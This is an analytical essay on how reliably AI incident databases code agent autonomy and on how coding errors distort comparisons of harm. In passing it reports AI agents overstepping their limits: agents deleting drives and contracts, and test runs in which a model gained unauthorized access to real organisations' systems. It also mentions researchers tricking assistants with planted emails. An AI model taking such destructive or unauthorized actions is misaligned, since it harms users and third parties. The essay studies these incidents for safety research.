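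Suppose two coders read 100 records, mark whether a person approved the harmful action, and agree on 90. If each coder marks half the records as approved, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. But if each coder marks only five records as approved, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The coders still agree on 90 records, but both marked all 90 as unapproved.

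Only 25 of the 336 Registry records in which a generative system acted are approval-gated. Two coders could therefore agree on more than 90% of these records while disagreeing on every approval-gated one, which would make their codes useless for studying approval.

Weighted kappa suits ordered levels because it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, while plain kappa treats all disagreements equally. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the number of steps between the two codes. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the total expected by chance.

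For example, two coders sort 30 records into "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Each uses every level ten times, and they disagree on six records. Plain kappa is 0.70. Weighted kappa is 0.85 if all six disagreements are between neighbouring levels, and 0.40 if all six are between "in the loop" and "out of the loop".

Weighted kappa makes sense only if each step between levels matters about equally, which is doubtful for autonomy. "In the loop" and "on the loop" are one step apart, but an agent has to wait for a person only when that person is in the loop. A study of approval should therefore also report unweighted kappa for that boundary, because weighted kappa could be high even if coders regularly confused the two levels.

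### Three disagreements in 139 incidents

In Wang and colleagues' study, two authors independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the study's collection, as low or high autonomy. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.95.

The paper doesn't give the number of disagreements, but a kappa of 0.95 implies about three among the 139 incidents if they split like the whole collection, about 65% low and 35% high. Chance agreement would then be 0.652² + 0.348² = 0.546, and observed agreement would be 0.546 + 0.95 × 0.454 = 0.977, or 136 of 139 incidents.

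This is a strong result for the distinction it covers. The same two authors were less consistent on all 12 types of failure, with kappa from 0.74 to 0.93. Luck is unlikely to explain much of the result. Even if the true rate of disagreement were 6%, about the highest that three disagreements in 139 incidents makes plausible, kappa would still be around 0.86. After the test, the two authors divided the other 556 incidents between them, so most of the collection has an autonomy code from only one person. At the test's rate of disagreement, the other author would have disagreed with about 12 of those codes.

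The test did not measure whether coders could distinguish approving from delegating or observing, because the high band combines all three. Suppose the coders had also recorded the user's role in the roughly 47 incidents they both rated high, and had agreed on only half. If the three roles were equally common, kappa for the role would be (0.5 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.25, while the published figure would still be 0.95. Actual agreement on the user's role would probably also be much lower than 0.95, because most reports contain little information about it.

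The coders had also written the codebook. They developed the failure types by coding a random subset of 200 incidents, then revised the definitions and recoded the subset in more than sixteen rounds. In that time, two people can settle many doubtful cases by talking, without writing down every rule. If they drew the 139 test incidents at random from the whole collection, about 40 would have come from the subset they already knew.

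Coders could disagree under the written definitions, since the consultant who clicked "approve" 300 times fits both bands. Either such cases are rare in the collection or the two authors shared a rule for them that isn't in the definitions. Coders who had only the published text would probably agree less often, and a test with a few of them would measure the difference.

### Autopilot and Copilot in the high band

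Two of the incidents that Wang and colleagues place in the high band show why a high kappa doesn't prove that the codes are right.

One case is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the car drove under a tractor-trailer that was crossing the highway. The driver had kept his hands off the wheel for almost all of the time Autopilot was on, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

Autopilot is an SAE Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it throughout. "High autonomy" is therefore wrong as a description of the product, but it is defensible as a description of the event, since this driver seems to have stopped supervising. The evidence for that is about his hands, though, and a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel.

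It is also unclear which band an attentive driver belongs in. The driver takes part in the driving, which fits the low band, but could also count as someone who observes while the system leads, which fits the high band. A reader who sees "high autonomy" next to a car crash will probably imagine a self-driving car and badly misunderstand what kind of product failed.

The autonomy code for GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to developers, is harder to defend. The incident is a 2022 class action in which the plaintiffs allege that Copilot reproduces open-source code without attribution or notice of the license. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who accepts a suggestion can't tell whether it is new or comes from someone else's project.

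The developer directs the work and decides on each of the tool's suggestions, which almost exactly matches the definition of the low band. Under CSETv1, the tool would be Level 3, the least autonomous level. It meets one part of the definition of the high band, because the developer approves what it proposes, but that band also requires the agent to take the lead and act on its own decisions. The tool's suggestions have no effect on the project until the developer accepts them. The developer lacked important information, which is a reason to doubt that the approval was informed, but it doesn't make the tool more autonomous.

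Other published examples are difficult to reconcile. Playground AI, an image tool, is in the low band for an incident in which it lightened a student's skin after she asked for a more professional headshot. Figma's Make Design is in the high band for answering generic prompts with designs that closely resembled Apple's weather app. In both cases a user typed a request and received a picture, so it is hard to see how the user's role differed.

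The coders may have partly sorted incidents by type of product, putting chatbots and consumer gadgets in the low band and vehicles and professional software in the high band. Two people who shared that habit would agree almost perfectly without measuring the user's role. The habit would also explain why a phone notification that nobody could stop counts as low autonomy. This is speculation, and it doesn't fit every example. The software company Cursor's customer-support bot is in the high band, even though it only answered customers' messages.

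### What CSET's survey found

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports the largest test of how well people agree on an AI system's autonomy. CSET had worked with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security on four draft schemes for classifying AI systems, and it tested whether people could use them. It recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks, and they made 1,831 classifications.

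Each respondent read short descriptions of three to five systems and chose levels for each. The systems included a missile defence system that fires interceptors, a program that plays the board game Go, and a credit-scoring tool whose recommendations go to a loan officer. Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65% chose the level that experts had assigned.

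Three of the schemes asked only about autonomy and impact, meaning how serious the consequences of the system's output could be. They used different words for the autonomy levels:

- high, medium, low and none;
- significant, some and minimal;
- action, decision and perception.

The other scheme asked for nine ratings, including autonomy as high, medium, low or none.

The categories "action, decision, perception" worked best. A system has *action* autonomy if it carries out an action without human involvement. It has *decision* autonomy if it produces a prediction or recommendation that a person has to act on. It has *perception* autonomy if it only flags information, which a person then evaluates before deciding and acting.

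Even with these labels, respondents did much worse on autonomy than on impact.

| Result with the best labels | Autonomy | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a consistent level | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Average share of a respondent's ratings that matched the experts' | 48% | 73% |

One of the eight systems was an air traffic control centre, which CSET included to see whether people would recognize that it wasn't AI.

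The 65% threshold makes the autonomy result look somewhat worse than it was. When Aiken lowered it to a simple majority, the share of systems with a consistent autonomy level more than doubled. So respondents often favored the same level, but a level that 40% of coders reject is still not very useful in a database.

The systems given consistent autonomy levels tended to be at the top of the scale. People apparently recognize a system that acts alone but disagree about systems that leave something for a person to do. If incident coders do the same, their errors will be concentrated around approval and supervision, the part of the scale that readers most want to study. Overall kappa could still be good despite these errors if most of the incidents involved agents that plainly acted alone.

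It is unclear how much the labels themselves helped. The scheme with "action, decision, perception" also had shorter definitions than the first scheme and no "none" level, and respondents used it on a different set of systems. The scheme with "significant, some, minimal" had the same two simplifications and also produced more consistent autonomy ratings than the first scheme. Labels that name what the system does are probably still a good idea, but some of the improvement may have come from cutting the text.

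### A summary grid and a confident majority

CSET also tested whether it helps to give people a summary grid, which Aiken calls a rubric, with a short description of each combination of autonomy and impact. It gave the grid to only some of the 182 people who used the first scheme. Those without it matched the experts on 43% of their ratings on average, and those with it did significantly better. In *Classifying AI Systems*, an interactive guide to the survey, Aiken and Dunn report that the version without the grid performed worst of all.

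Respondents still disagreed about autonomy when they had the grid available. Aiken also calculated how often any two respondents chose the same level for a system. The lowest figure was 28%, for the autonomy of two systems that respondents rated with the grid available. One was a tool that scores the quality of face images, and the other was a detector that shows an aircraft crew possible people in the water. People picking at random from the four levels would have agreed 25% of the time. The highest figure was 94%, for the impact of the missile defence system.

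In the scheme with nine ratings, only one system, Caster, received a consistent autonomy level. Caster predicts harmful drug interactions, and scientists then evaluate its predictions. Of the respondents who rated it, 76% chose medium autonomy, while the experts had chosen low.

This is an example of agreement without accuracy if the experts were right, but they may not have been. Usually three to five experts classified each system, but sometimes only one did, and they disagreed on some ratings, so Aiken considers accuracy the weaker of her two measures. Under the "action, decision, perception" definitions, a system that makes a prediction for a person to act on belongs at the middle level, which is where the majority put Caster. The experts and the public may have had different ideas of what "medium" meant.

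Expertise may not help much. CSET also gave the survey to 11 US government officials, who rated 29% of autonomy levels consistently, compared with 57% of impact levels. Each system had only four to six ratings from this group, so the exact percentages mean little, but the officials, like the public, were less consistent on autonomy than on impact. Members of the public who said they knew more about AI were no more accurate than the rest.

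The survey is a poor guide to how often a trained incident coder would make mistakes. The respondents were lay people who spent just under 11 minutes on average on the whole task, and only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI. A trained coder with a codebook and more time should do better. But the respondents had easier material, because CSET wrote the descriptions to contain enough information for a classification, and in a couple of cases the system's developers wrote or checked them. An incident coder working from a newspaper article about a deleted database may not have enough information.

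The descriptions also covered how each system normally works, so nobody had to establish what a person did on a particular day. None of the systems was a modern agent that asks for permission under one setting and acts without it under another. The survey is more useful as a test of the definitions' wording. Respondents most often complained that the definitions were unclear, and next most often asked for more examples.

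### Language models and expert reviewers

In June 2026, a pilot for MIT's incident tracker compared eight language models with human experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the original reports on ten incidents from the AI Incident Database and classified each incident under five taxonomies. Autonomy wasn't one of the five, but the pilot shows how far two experts can differ when they read the same reports.

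Weighted kappa between the two reviewers was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. By a common rule of thumb, these count as "fair" and "moderate" agreement. The severity figure comes from 100 ratings, because the reviewers rated ten types of harm for each incident. The risk figure comes from only ten ratings, so changing one could change the figure a lot.

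The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels, which MIT used to judge the models. Several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' kappa was only 0.31, so this isn't very impressive. The comparison also favours the models. Discussion corrects some of each reviewer's mistakes, so a coder as good as the reviewers will usually agree more with the consensus than with either reviewer alone.

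On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After MIT added clarifications to the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human figure on all five taxonomies. But MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so they may work less well on new ones. To check this, MIT plans to set aside some incidents that human experts have reviewed.

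Claude Opus 4.6 also gave the same answer 94% of the time when MIT repeated the task, the highest rate among the eight models. For an autonomy field, this consistency would be only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that enters "fully autonomous" whenever a story doesn't mention approval would be perfectly consistent and could be wrong every time.

### Disagreement about what counts as an agent

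Before choosing an autonomy level, a coder has to decide whether the incident involved an agent at all. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) offers some evidence on how reliable that decision is. It proposes a scheme for governing companies' AI agents and tests it on public incidents. Language models screened 363 candidates for cases in which a system planned and used tools over several steps, then assigned each case to whichever of four layers of control had failed.

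Claude Opus 4.8 gave different answers on 16 candidates when given two differently worded prompts, for a kappa of 0.83. Telukunta and colleagues rightly describe this as a test of the instructions, since both sets of answers came from the same model. When they gave one of the prompts to GPT-5.6-terra, a model from another provider, disagreements doubled to 32 and kappa fell to 0.643. Most of the disagreements were about whether the system had acted autonomously over several steps, and relatively few were about which layer had failed.

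The models agreed on 331 of 363 candidates (91%), but kappa was only 0.643 because they rejected most candidates and would have agreed on about 75% by chance. After the first author reviewed the 32 disputed cases, the number of incidents in the final collection rose from 50 to 62, an increase of 24%. This would have changed any count of autonomous incidents, even if every autonomy level had been correct.

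The two models agreed even less about additional layers that had contributed to an incident. One of these layers covers human oversight, including cases where a person was supposed to intervene but lacked the capacity or authority. Telukunta and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of layers that both models listed by the number that at least one listed. The average was 0.173, where 1 would mean identical lists. They don't give a separate figure for oversight, but an overlap this low is a reason to distrust such codes from a single model.

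Human coders seem to do better at recognizing agents, at least with a broad definition. When Wang and colleagues tested their screening on 50 candidates, kappa was 0.85, still lower than their figure for autonomy. The screening decision also covered whether any harm had occurred and whether it arose between the agent and people.

### Labels that nobody seems to have compared

Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistics for the Agent Incident Registry because, they explain, its records were not coded independently. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels visible.

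That was the right decision, because people tend to accept an existing answer if it looks reasonable. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, would have chosen a different autonomy level for 20 of every 100 records. If 15 of those 20 existing labels seem defensible to her, she changes only five, and the two people appear to agree on 95% of records rather than 80%. Her review would still catch obvious mistakes, but the 95% would mostly measure how willing she is to overrule a colleague.

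The Registry marks 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total, as debatable on whether the agent itself acted or played some other part, such as being the target of an attack. It has no similar mark for autonomy, so readers can't tell how many records were borderline between, for example, approval-gated and semi-autonomous.

CSETv1 is the most promising source for measuring how often coders agree on autonomy in incident records, because two annotators code every incident independently. The AI Incident Database lists the annotators' work as separate taxonomies, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, each with its own field for the autonomy level. In principle, anyone with both sets of labels could match them by incident and calculate kappa.

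A search found no such calculation, although one may exist. Paeth and colleagues, who include one of the taxonomy's creators, write that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them. They attribute some of the remaining variation to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. They give no figures, and their comment is about the taxonomy as a whole.

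Calculating agreement would take little work, and the result would be fairly precise. CSET had coded 214 incidents by 2024, and with two labels for each and a kappa near 0.6, the margin of error would be about 0.1 either way. Whoever does the calculation should check that the labels date from before the peer review, since annotators who corrected their entries afterwards would seem to agree more than they originally did. They should also report agreement for each pair of levels separately. CSETv1 separates systems whose actions a human approves from those a human only watches, so its labels could test how consistently coders draw that boundary, which Wang and colleagues' two bands could not.

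## How ambiguous codes distort comparisons

The Agent Incident Registry is weaker evidence than it seems that supervised agents do less damage. In the 336 records where a generative system itself acted, the share with realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence, rises with the autonomy level. It is 7 of 83 for assistants (8%), 2 of 25 for approval-gated copilots (8%), 40 of 169 for semi-autonomous systems (24%) and 32 of 59 for fully autonomous ones (54%). Kumar and colleagues do not interpret this increase as an effect of autonomy, and their tables support that decision. Most of the increase reflects how the events became public, and coding a few records differently would change the figures considerably.

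### How the events became public

Kumar and colleagues give each record a disclosure class. Field events are either attacks in the wild or safety failures with no attacker. The other records are research demonstrations or flaws reported to the vendor (responsible disclosure). Each cell below gives the number of records with realized harm out of the total.

| Disclosure class | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
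|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Field events as a share of the group | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

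Realized harm occurred in 78 of the 94 field events (83%) but in three of the 242 disclosures and demonstrations (1%). The share of a group's records with realized harm is therefore close to its share of field events, whatever the group's autonomy level.

The mix of disclosure classes accounts for about 85% of the 46-point gap in realized harm between approval-gated and fully autonomous records. If autonomy made no difference, so that every field event had an 83% chance of realized harm and every other record a 1% chance, the four groups would have realized-harm rates of 8%, 8%, 26% and 47%. The gap between approval-gated and fully autonomous records would still be 39 points.

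The mix of records depends on who publishes reports and what they cover. A researcher can trick an AI office assistant with a planted email and publish the result without harming anyone, and may do so every month. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the overall share with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues also report standardized shares, which estimate how often records at each autonomy level would show realized harm if all four levels had the same mix of disclosure classes. For each level, they weight the share with realized harm in each disclosure class by that class's share of the full catalog of 487 records, then add the results. The standardized shares are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. They no longer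 rise steadily with autonomy, and semi-autonomous systems have the lowest share.

The standardized figures deserve little trust either, particularly the 41%. The 336 records include only two approval-gated field events, and the full catalog has only three (one attack in the wild and two safety failures). All three had realized harm and the other approval-gated records had none, so the 41% equals the share of field events in the whole catalog (202 of 487). If the attack had failed, the standardized share would have been 19%. Finding harm in two events out of two is statistically compatible with any true share above about a third.

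Standardizing may also remove part of the effect a reader wants to measure. If approval steps work, they make field events rare among approval-gated agents, and giving every group the same share of field events would hide that benefit. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the comparison within classes as a check on how records were found, not as a causal adjustment. Neither the raw gap of 46 points nor the standardized gap of four points estimates the effect of an approval step.

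Some statistical checks could make the raw gap look sturdier than it is. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set out what it would take to test whether automation makes failures more harmful. One tool they recommend is the E-value, which indicates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a difference away. If harm is RR times as likely in one group as in the other:

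E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Fully autonomous records are 6.8 times as likely as approval-gated ones to involve realized harm. This gives an E-value of about 13, meaning that a hidden factor could explain the difference if it were associated with both autonomy and harm by a ratio of about 13. Disclosure class comes close to explaining it. Field events are seven times as common among fully autonomous records as among approval-gated ones, and 67 times as likely as other records to involve realized harm. The first ratio is below 13, but the second is large enough to nearly make up for it.

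### Random errors and errors that follow the outcome

Coding errors would distort the comparison even if a database had collected every incident. The distortion depends on whether the errors are related to the outcome. In an invented example, 100 incidents involve approval-gated agents, 20 of them severe, and another 100 involve autonomous agents, 50 of them severe. Coders then make two kinds of mistakes.

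| Codes | Approval-gated, severe | Autonomous, severe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 points |
| A random 20% of each group swapped | 26 of 100 (26%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | 18 points |
| Half of the severe approval-gated incidents coded as autonomous | 10 of 90 (11%) | 60 of 110 (55%) | 43 points |

Randomly miscoding incidents between two autonomy levels makes the groups more alike, because each contains some of the other's incidents. Epidemiologists call this non-differential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that it usually biases an estimate toward no effect. If the chance of a wrong code depends on the outcome, the misclassification is differential and can bias the estimate in either direction.

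Errors that depend on the outcome are much harder to notice than random swaps. They affect only ten of the 200 codes, while the random swaps affect 40. Measured against the correct codes, kappa would be 0.90 for the outcome-dependent errors and 0.60 for the random ones, so the dataset that exaggerates the gap would look more reliable than the one that understates it. Outcome-dependent errors can also create a gap where none exists. If 20 incidents in each group were severe and coders again moved ten of the severe approval-gated incidents to the other group, the severe shares would be 11% for the approval-gated group and 27% for the other.

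With more than two autonomy levels, random coding errors don't necessarily make a finding conservative. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a review of studies of workers' exposure to fumes, points out that non-differential errors among several exposure categories can lead a study to overstate a risk, especially when they mix categories that aren't next to each other.

The same can happen with an autonomy field. Suppose there are 100 incidents at each of three levels, and 20 are severe with a person in the loop, 20 with a person on the loop and 50 with everyone out of the loop. Coders misread a random 20 of the out-of-the-loop incidents as in the loop, perhaps because the article mentions a manager who approved the project. Ten of those 20 are severe, so the in-the-loop group now has 30 severe incidents out of 120, or 25%. Having a person approve each action now looks more dangerous than having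 a person watch, although the true share of severe incidents is 20% for both.

### Why the outcome can affect the code

Coders nearly always know how an incident ended, because the damage is why anyone reported it. In medicine, knowing the outcome changes how people judge earlier events. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three fictional hospital incidents together with the findings of an investigation. The events were the same for everyone, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death. On a five-point scale, average ratings of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The number of punitive recommendations rose from 42 to 67. People with expertise in patient safety were also affected, but less.

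The effect on responsibility was small, and nobody in that experiment coded autonomy. The experiment is still relevant because coding autonomy means recording who was in charge, which is close to judging who was responsible. The direction of the bias is harder to predict. A coder who wants to hold a person responsible for a lost database could look harder for an employee who clicked "approve" and then enter a lower level of autonomy, while a coder who blames the agent could enter a higher one.

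Research on how people judge AI systems doesn't settle whether harm makes an AI seem more independent. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI as more of a cause than the user and as more blameworthy, and 20% of their explanations mentioned its autonomy. But Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed an artificial agent less, and credited it with less knowledge, when it caused harm than when it avoided harm by luck. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people want to make sure someone is responsible. The two findings are compatible because the first study compares the AI with its user, while the second compares a harmful outcome with a harmless one. The second comparison is closer to the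 coder's problem, and it doesn't support the idea that harm makes people see an AI as more independent.

Coding errors can depend on an incident's outcome even if coders are unbiased, because the outcome affects what people tell reporters. If the consultant's email agent had deleted only newsletters, she might have told a friend that she had clicked "approve" 300 times. It deleted two contracts, so she leaves out the clicking, and a careful coder enters "out of the loop". Approvals would then go unrecorded more often in severe incidents than in mild ones, which is the error that widened the gap to 43 points. But severe incidents also attract investigators and lawyers, who may uncover an approval that nobody would have looked for after a minor loss.

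The Registry codes the highest independence an agent shows in an event, which could add to the problem. A researcher demonstrating a flaw often stops after the agent takes one forbidden step, while an agent that does real damage may take many more. The same agent could therefore show more independence in a harmful event than in a demonstration. How often this changes a code is unknown.

### How few records it takes

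A few wrong codes can substantially change the Registry's own comparison. As coded, 54% of fully autonomous records and 24% of semi-autonomous records involve realized harm, a gap of about 31 points. If ten of the harmful fully autonomous records really belong in the semi-autonomous group, the shares become 45% and 28%, and the gap falls to 17 points. Moving ten harmful records the other way gives 61% and 19%, a gap of 42 points. Each test changes only 3% of the 336 codes.

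The approval-gated group is so small that even fewer changes would affect its results. Some of the 40 semi-autonomous records with realized harm may have involved an approval step that the source didn't mention. If just five did, the share of approval-gated records with realized harm would rise from 8% to 23% and the semi-autonomous share would fall from 24% to 21%, so approval-gated agents would no longer appear to do better than semi-autonomous ones.

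These changes are hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the Registry's curators made these errors. But without independent second codes, nobody can estimate the number of errors of each kind. Kumar and colleagues give confidence intervals for their harm shares, but these cover chance variation, not miscoding.

### Leaving out, guessing or bounding the unknowns

Analysts have to decide what to do with records coded "unknown". Leaving them out is fair only if they resemble the rest, and they often don't, since a short report on a minor loss is less likely to mention an approval step than a long investigation of a major one. A rule such as "if the source mentions no approval, enter autonomous" hides this problem, because it codes an agent as autonomous even when the source simply left out the approval step.

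The third option is to calculate the highest and lowest results that the unknown records could produce. Kumar and colleagues do this for the 113 records in the full catalog where it is debatable whether the agent itself acted. As coded, the agent acted in 380 records, and 124 of those (33%) had realized harm. Leaving out the debatable records gives 100 of 315 (32%), so they appear to make little difference to the rate.

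The bounds are much less reassuring, since the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 42%. The lower bound counts every debatable record without harm as one in which the agent acted, and no debatable record with harm. The upper bound does the reverse. A larger collection with the same proportion of debatable records would not narrow this range, because the bounds do not depend on chance.

The same method works for comparing autonomy levels. In another invented example, coders identify 50 approval-gated incidents, 10 of them severe, and 50 autonomous incidents, 25 of them severe. They mark some other incidents as "unknown", and 30% of these are severe.

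| Treatment of the unknowns | Gap with 20 unknown | Gap with 60 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 30 points | 30 points |
| All guessed to be autonomous | 24 points | 19 points |
| Smallest possible gap | 10 points | −14 points |
| Largest possible gap | 40 points | 52 points |

With 20 unknowns, the autonomous group has the higher share of severe incidents whichever way the unknowns are resolved, but the size of the gap is uncertain. With 60 unknowns, the direction of the gap is also uncertain. Someone who left out the unknowns would report a 30-point gap in both cases, which would hide this difference.

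Bounds can be too wide to be useful, and the extreme cases are often unlikely. An analyst may have good reasons to narrow the bounds, such as logs from a sample of the unknown incidents. Stating those reasons is better than building them into an unstated guess. Analysts can't currently calculate such bounds for autonomy from the Registry, because none of its 336 records has an unknown or borderline autonomy code.

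### Trends that come from the codebook

A change in how a code is defined can look like a change in the incidents themselves. Suppose a database adds 100 incidents every year, of which 30 involve an action that a person approved, 50 an unapproved action within a delegated task, and 20 an agent running in a continuous loop. In the first year, the codebook defines "autonomous" as acting without approval, so coders apply the label to 70 incidents. The next year, a new edition reserves the label for continuous loops, and coders apply it to 20. A chart of the two years would show autonomous incidents falling by more than two-thirds, although agents and their users behaved as before.

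Definitions in use differ by about as much. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves Tesla crashes out of one analysis of self-driving cars because a person was supervising, so the cars were not "autonomous". Wang and colleagues put a fatal Tesla crash in their high-autonomy band. A database that switched from one approach to the other could gain or lose a whole category of incidents. If a language model does the coding, replacing it with a newer model can have the same effect, even if the written definitions don't change.

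To limit this problem, Kumar and colleagues froze their analysis data on 5 September 2026 and keep later updates in separate versions. They correct old records in place and note the source of each correction. Repeating the analysis on the live version could therefore give different shares even without new incidents, and the frozen copy makes it possible to find out why.

Even with stable definitions, some trends would not be meaningful. The Registry's yearly harm shares change with the mix of field events and demonstrations, and its 2026 figures stop in early September. Wang and colleagues have a related problem when they compare autonomy levels. Their incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly from the later years, so comparing low with high autonomy partly means comparing old products with new ones.

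### The runs that nobody counts

Even if every code were correct, incident records would leave out the agents that worked without trouble. Srivastava and Sah give a made-up example that shows how this affects a harm share. A lender uses an AI system to decide 1,000 credit applications a month, and 30 of the decisions (3%) involve a technical failure. With almost no human review, 85% of these failures cause harm, or 25.5 a month. When people review the decisions, they catch 85% of the failures, which leaves 4.5 a month that cause harm.

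If an incident database recorded every harmful case but none of the failures that reviewers caught, its harm share would be 100% with or without review, even though review prevented more than four-fifths of the harm. To see the benefit, a researcher would need the number of applications or the number of caught failures. The Registry has neither for the agents it covers, just as US crash reports don't include the miles that vehicles travel.

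Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supplies a small part of what is missing. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made by agents that its customers had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

Dividing incidents by usage doesn't give a meaningful comparison here. Approval-gated records are 7% of the 336 in the Registry. If agents with a human in the loop "in some way" make 73% of all tool calls, as Anthropic estimates, they would have about 34 times fewer incidents per call than the rest. But "in some way" is much broader than the Registry's definition of an approval-gated copilot, and the usage sample covers only Anthropic's customers over a few months. Most of the approval-gated records are also disclosures or demonstrations, which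 don't reflect ordinary use. Anthropic's model Claude generated the usage labels, and the company acknowledges that a customer may have a person review the work at a stage Anthropic can't see.

In the same data, a human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Unsupervised agents therefore tend to get harder work, so a higher incident rate among them could be due to task difficulty rather than the lack of supervision. A fair comparison would have to match agents on task difficulty as well as count their runs.

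Complete counts are rare, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives one for testing. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

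This is a real rate because the company had kept transcripts of the runs in which nothing happened. We still can't use it to answer the question about approval, because the usual safeguards were switched off in these tests and the company doesn't divide the runs by level of supervision. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. Without the review, the intrusions would probably not have appeared in a public database.

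Measuring use can reveal possible trends that incident counts alone would hide, as data on self-driving cars show. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the news, and found almost no relationship between the monthly totals (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). Over the four years with mileage data, incident counts were flat, while incidents per million miles tended to fall. The decline wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

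Incident counts can be used more modestly, as minimums. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so much AI-related harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A lower bound can show that a problem has reached a certain scale, but it doesn't help with comparisons. If one group had at least 25 incidents and another had at least 59, the first group may still have had more.

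Srivastava and Sah estimate that a credible comparison would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them at low automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm. It would also need levels assigned by experts with a kappa above 0.75, amounts for the losses, and a count of the deployments the incidents came from. The Registry has 25 approval-gated records. Adding the 83 assistant records would bring the total above 75, but people may not have approved what those assistants did.

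More incidents would not be enough to show whether supervision helps if cautious organisations both supervise their agents and test them better. Srivastava and Sah suggest looking for rules that change the level of automation for reasons unrelated to the risk. Suppose a bank requires a person to approve every payment above $10,000. Payments of $9,900 and $10,100 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden drop in losses just above the limit would be good evidence that approval helps. The bank would have to provide its full payment log, including the payments that went well.

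### Comparisons that don't need rates

Incident records can still support claims about what has happened and how. One well-documented case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and readers can check that case's autonomy code against its sources without relying on the codes for the several hundred other cases.

Wang and colleagues mostly make this kind of comparison. For each type of failure, they read the low- and high-autonomy incidents separately and compared descriptions of what typically went wrong in each set. All 12 types occurred at both levels, but in different forms. One type is failure that nobody can effectively repair. At low autonomy, it usually involved something the system had said, as when Microsoft Copilot falsely portrayed a German journalist as a criminal and the false result came back three days after its removal. At high autonomy, it involved something the agent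 had done, as when Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's temporary files, deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

A designer can conclude from this that an agent able to delete files needs a way to undo deletions, which is a different remedy from a form for correcting false statements. That advice would be just as good if the true ratio of high- to low-autonomy incidents were ten times the ratio in the databases. Claims that something never happens are weaker. For example, Wang and colleagues needed no new failure type for high autonomy, but they admit that this may be partly because most of the incidents collected were low-autonomy.

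Some of the counts are also too lopsided for coding errors alone to explain. Coders assigned high autonomy to 54 of the 60 visible failures that nobody could stop in time (90%), compared with 35% of the whole collection. About 33 of those 54 codes would have to be wrong for the true share to be no higher than 35%. Reporting habits and the definitions of the two bands could still explain some of the difference.

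Comparisons within a single incident avoid many of the problems with collecting records, because the product and the people stay the same. In the PocketOS case, the agent's deletion took effect immediately, but Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. This shows, without data from other incidents, that a delay was technically possible.

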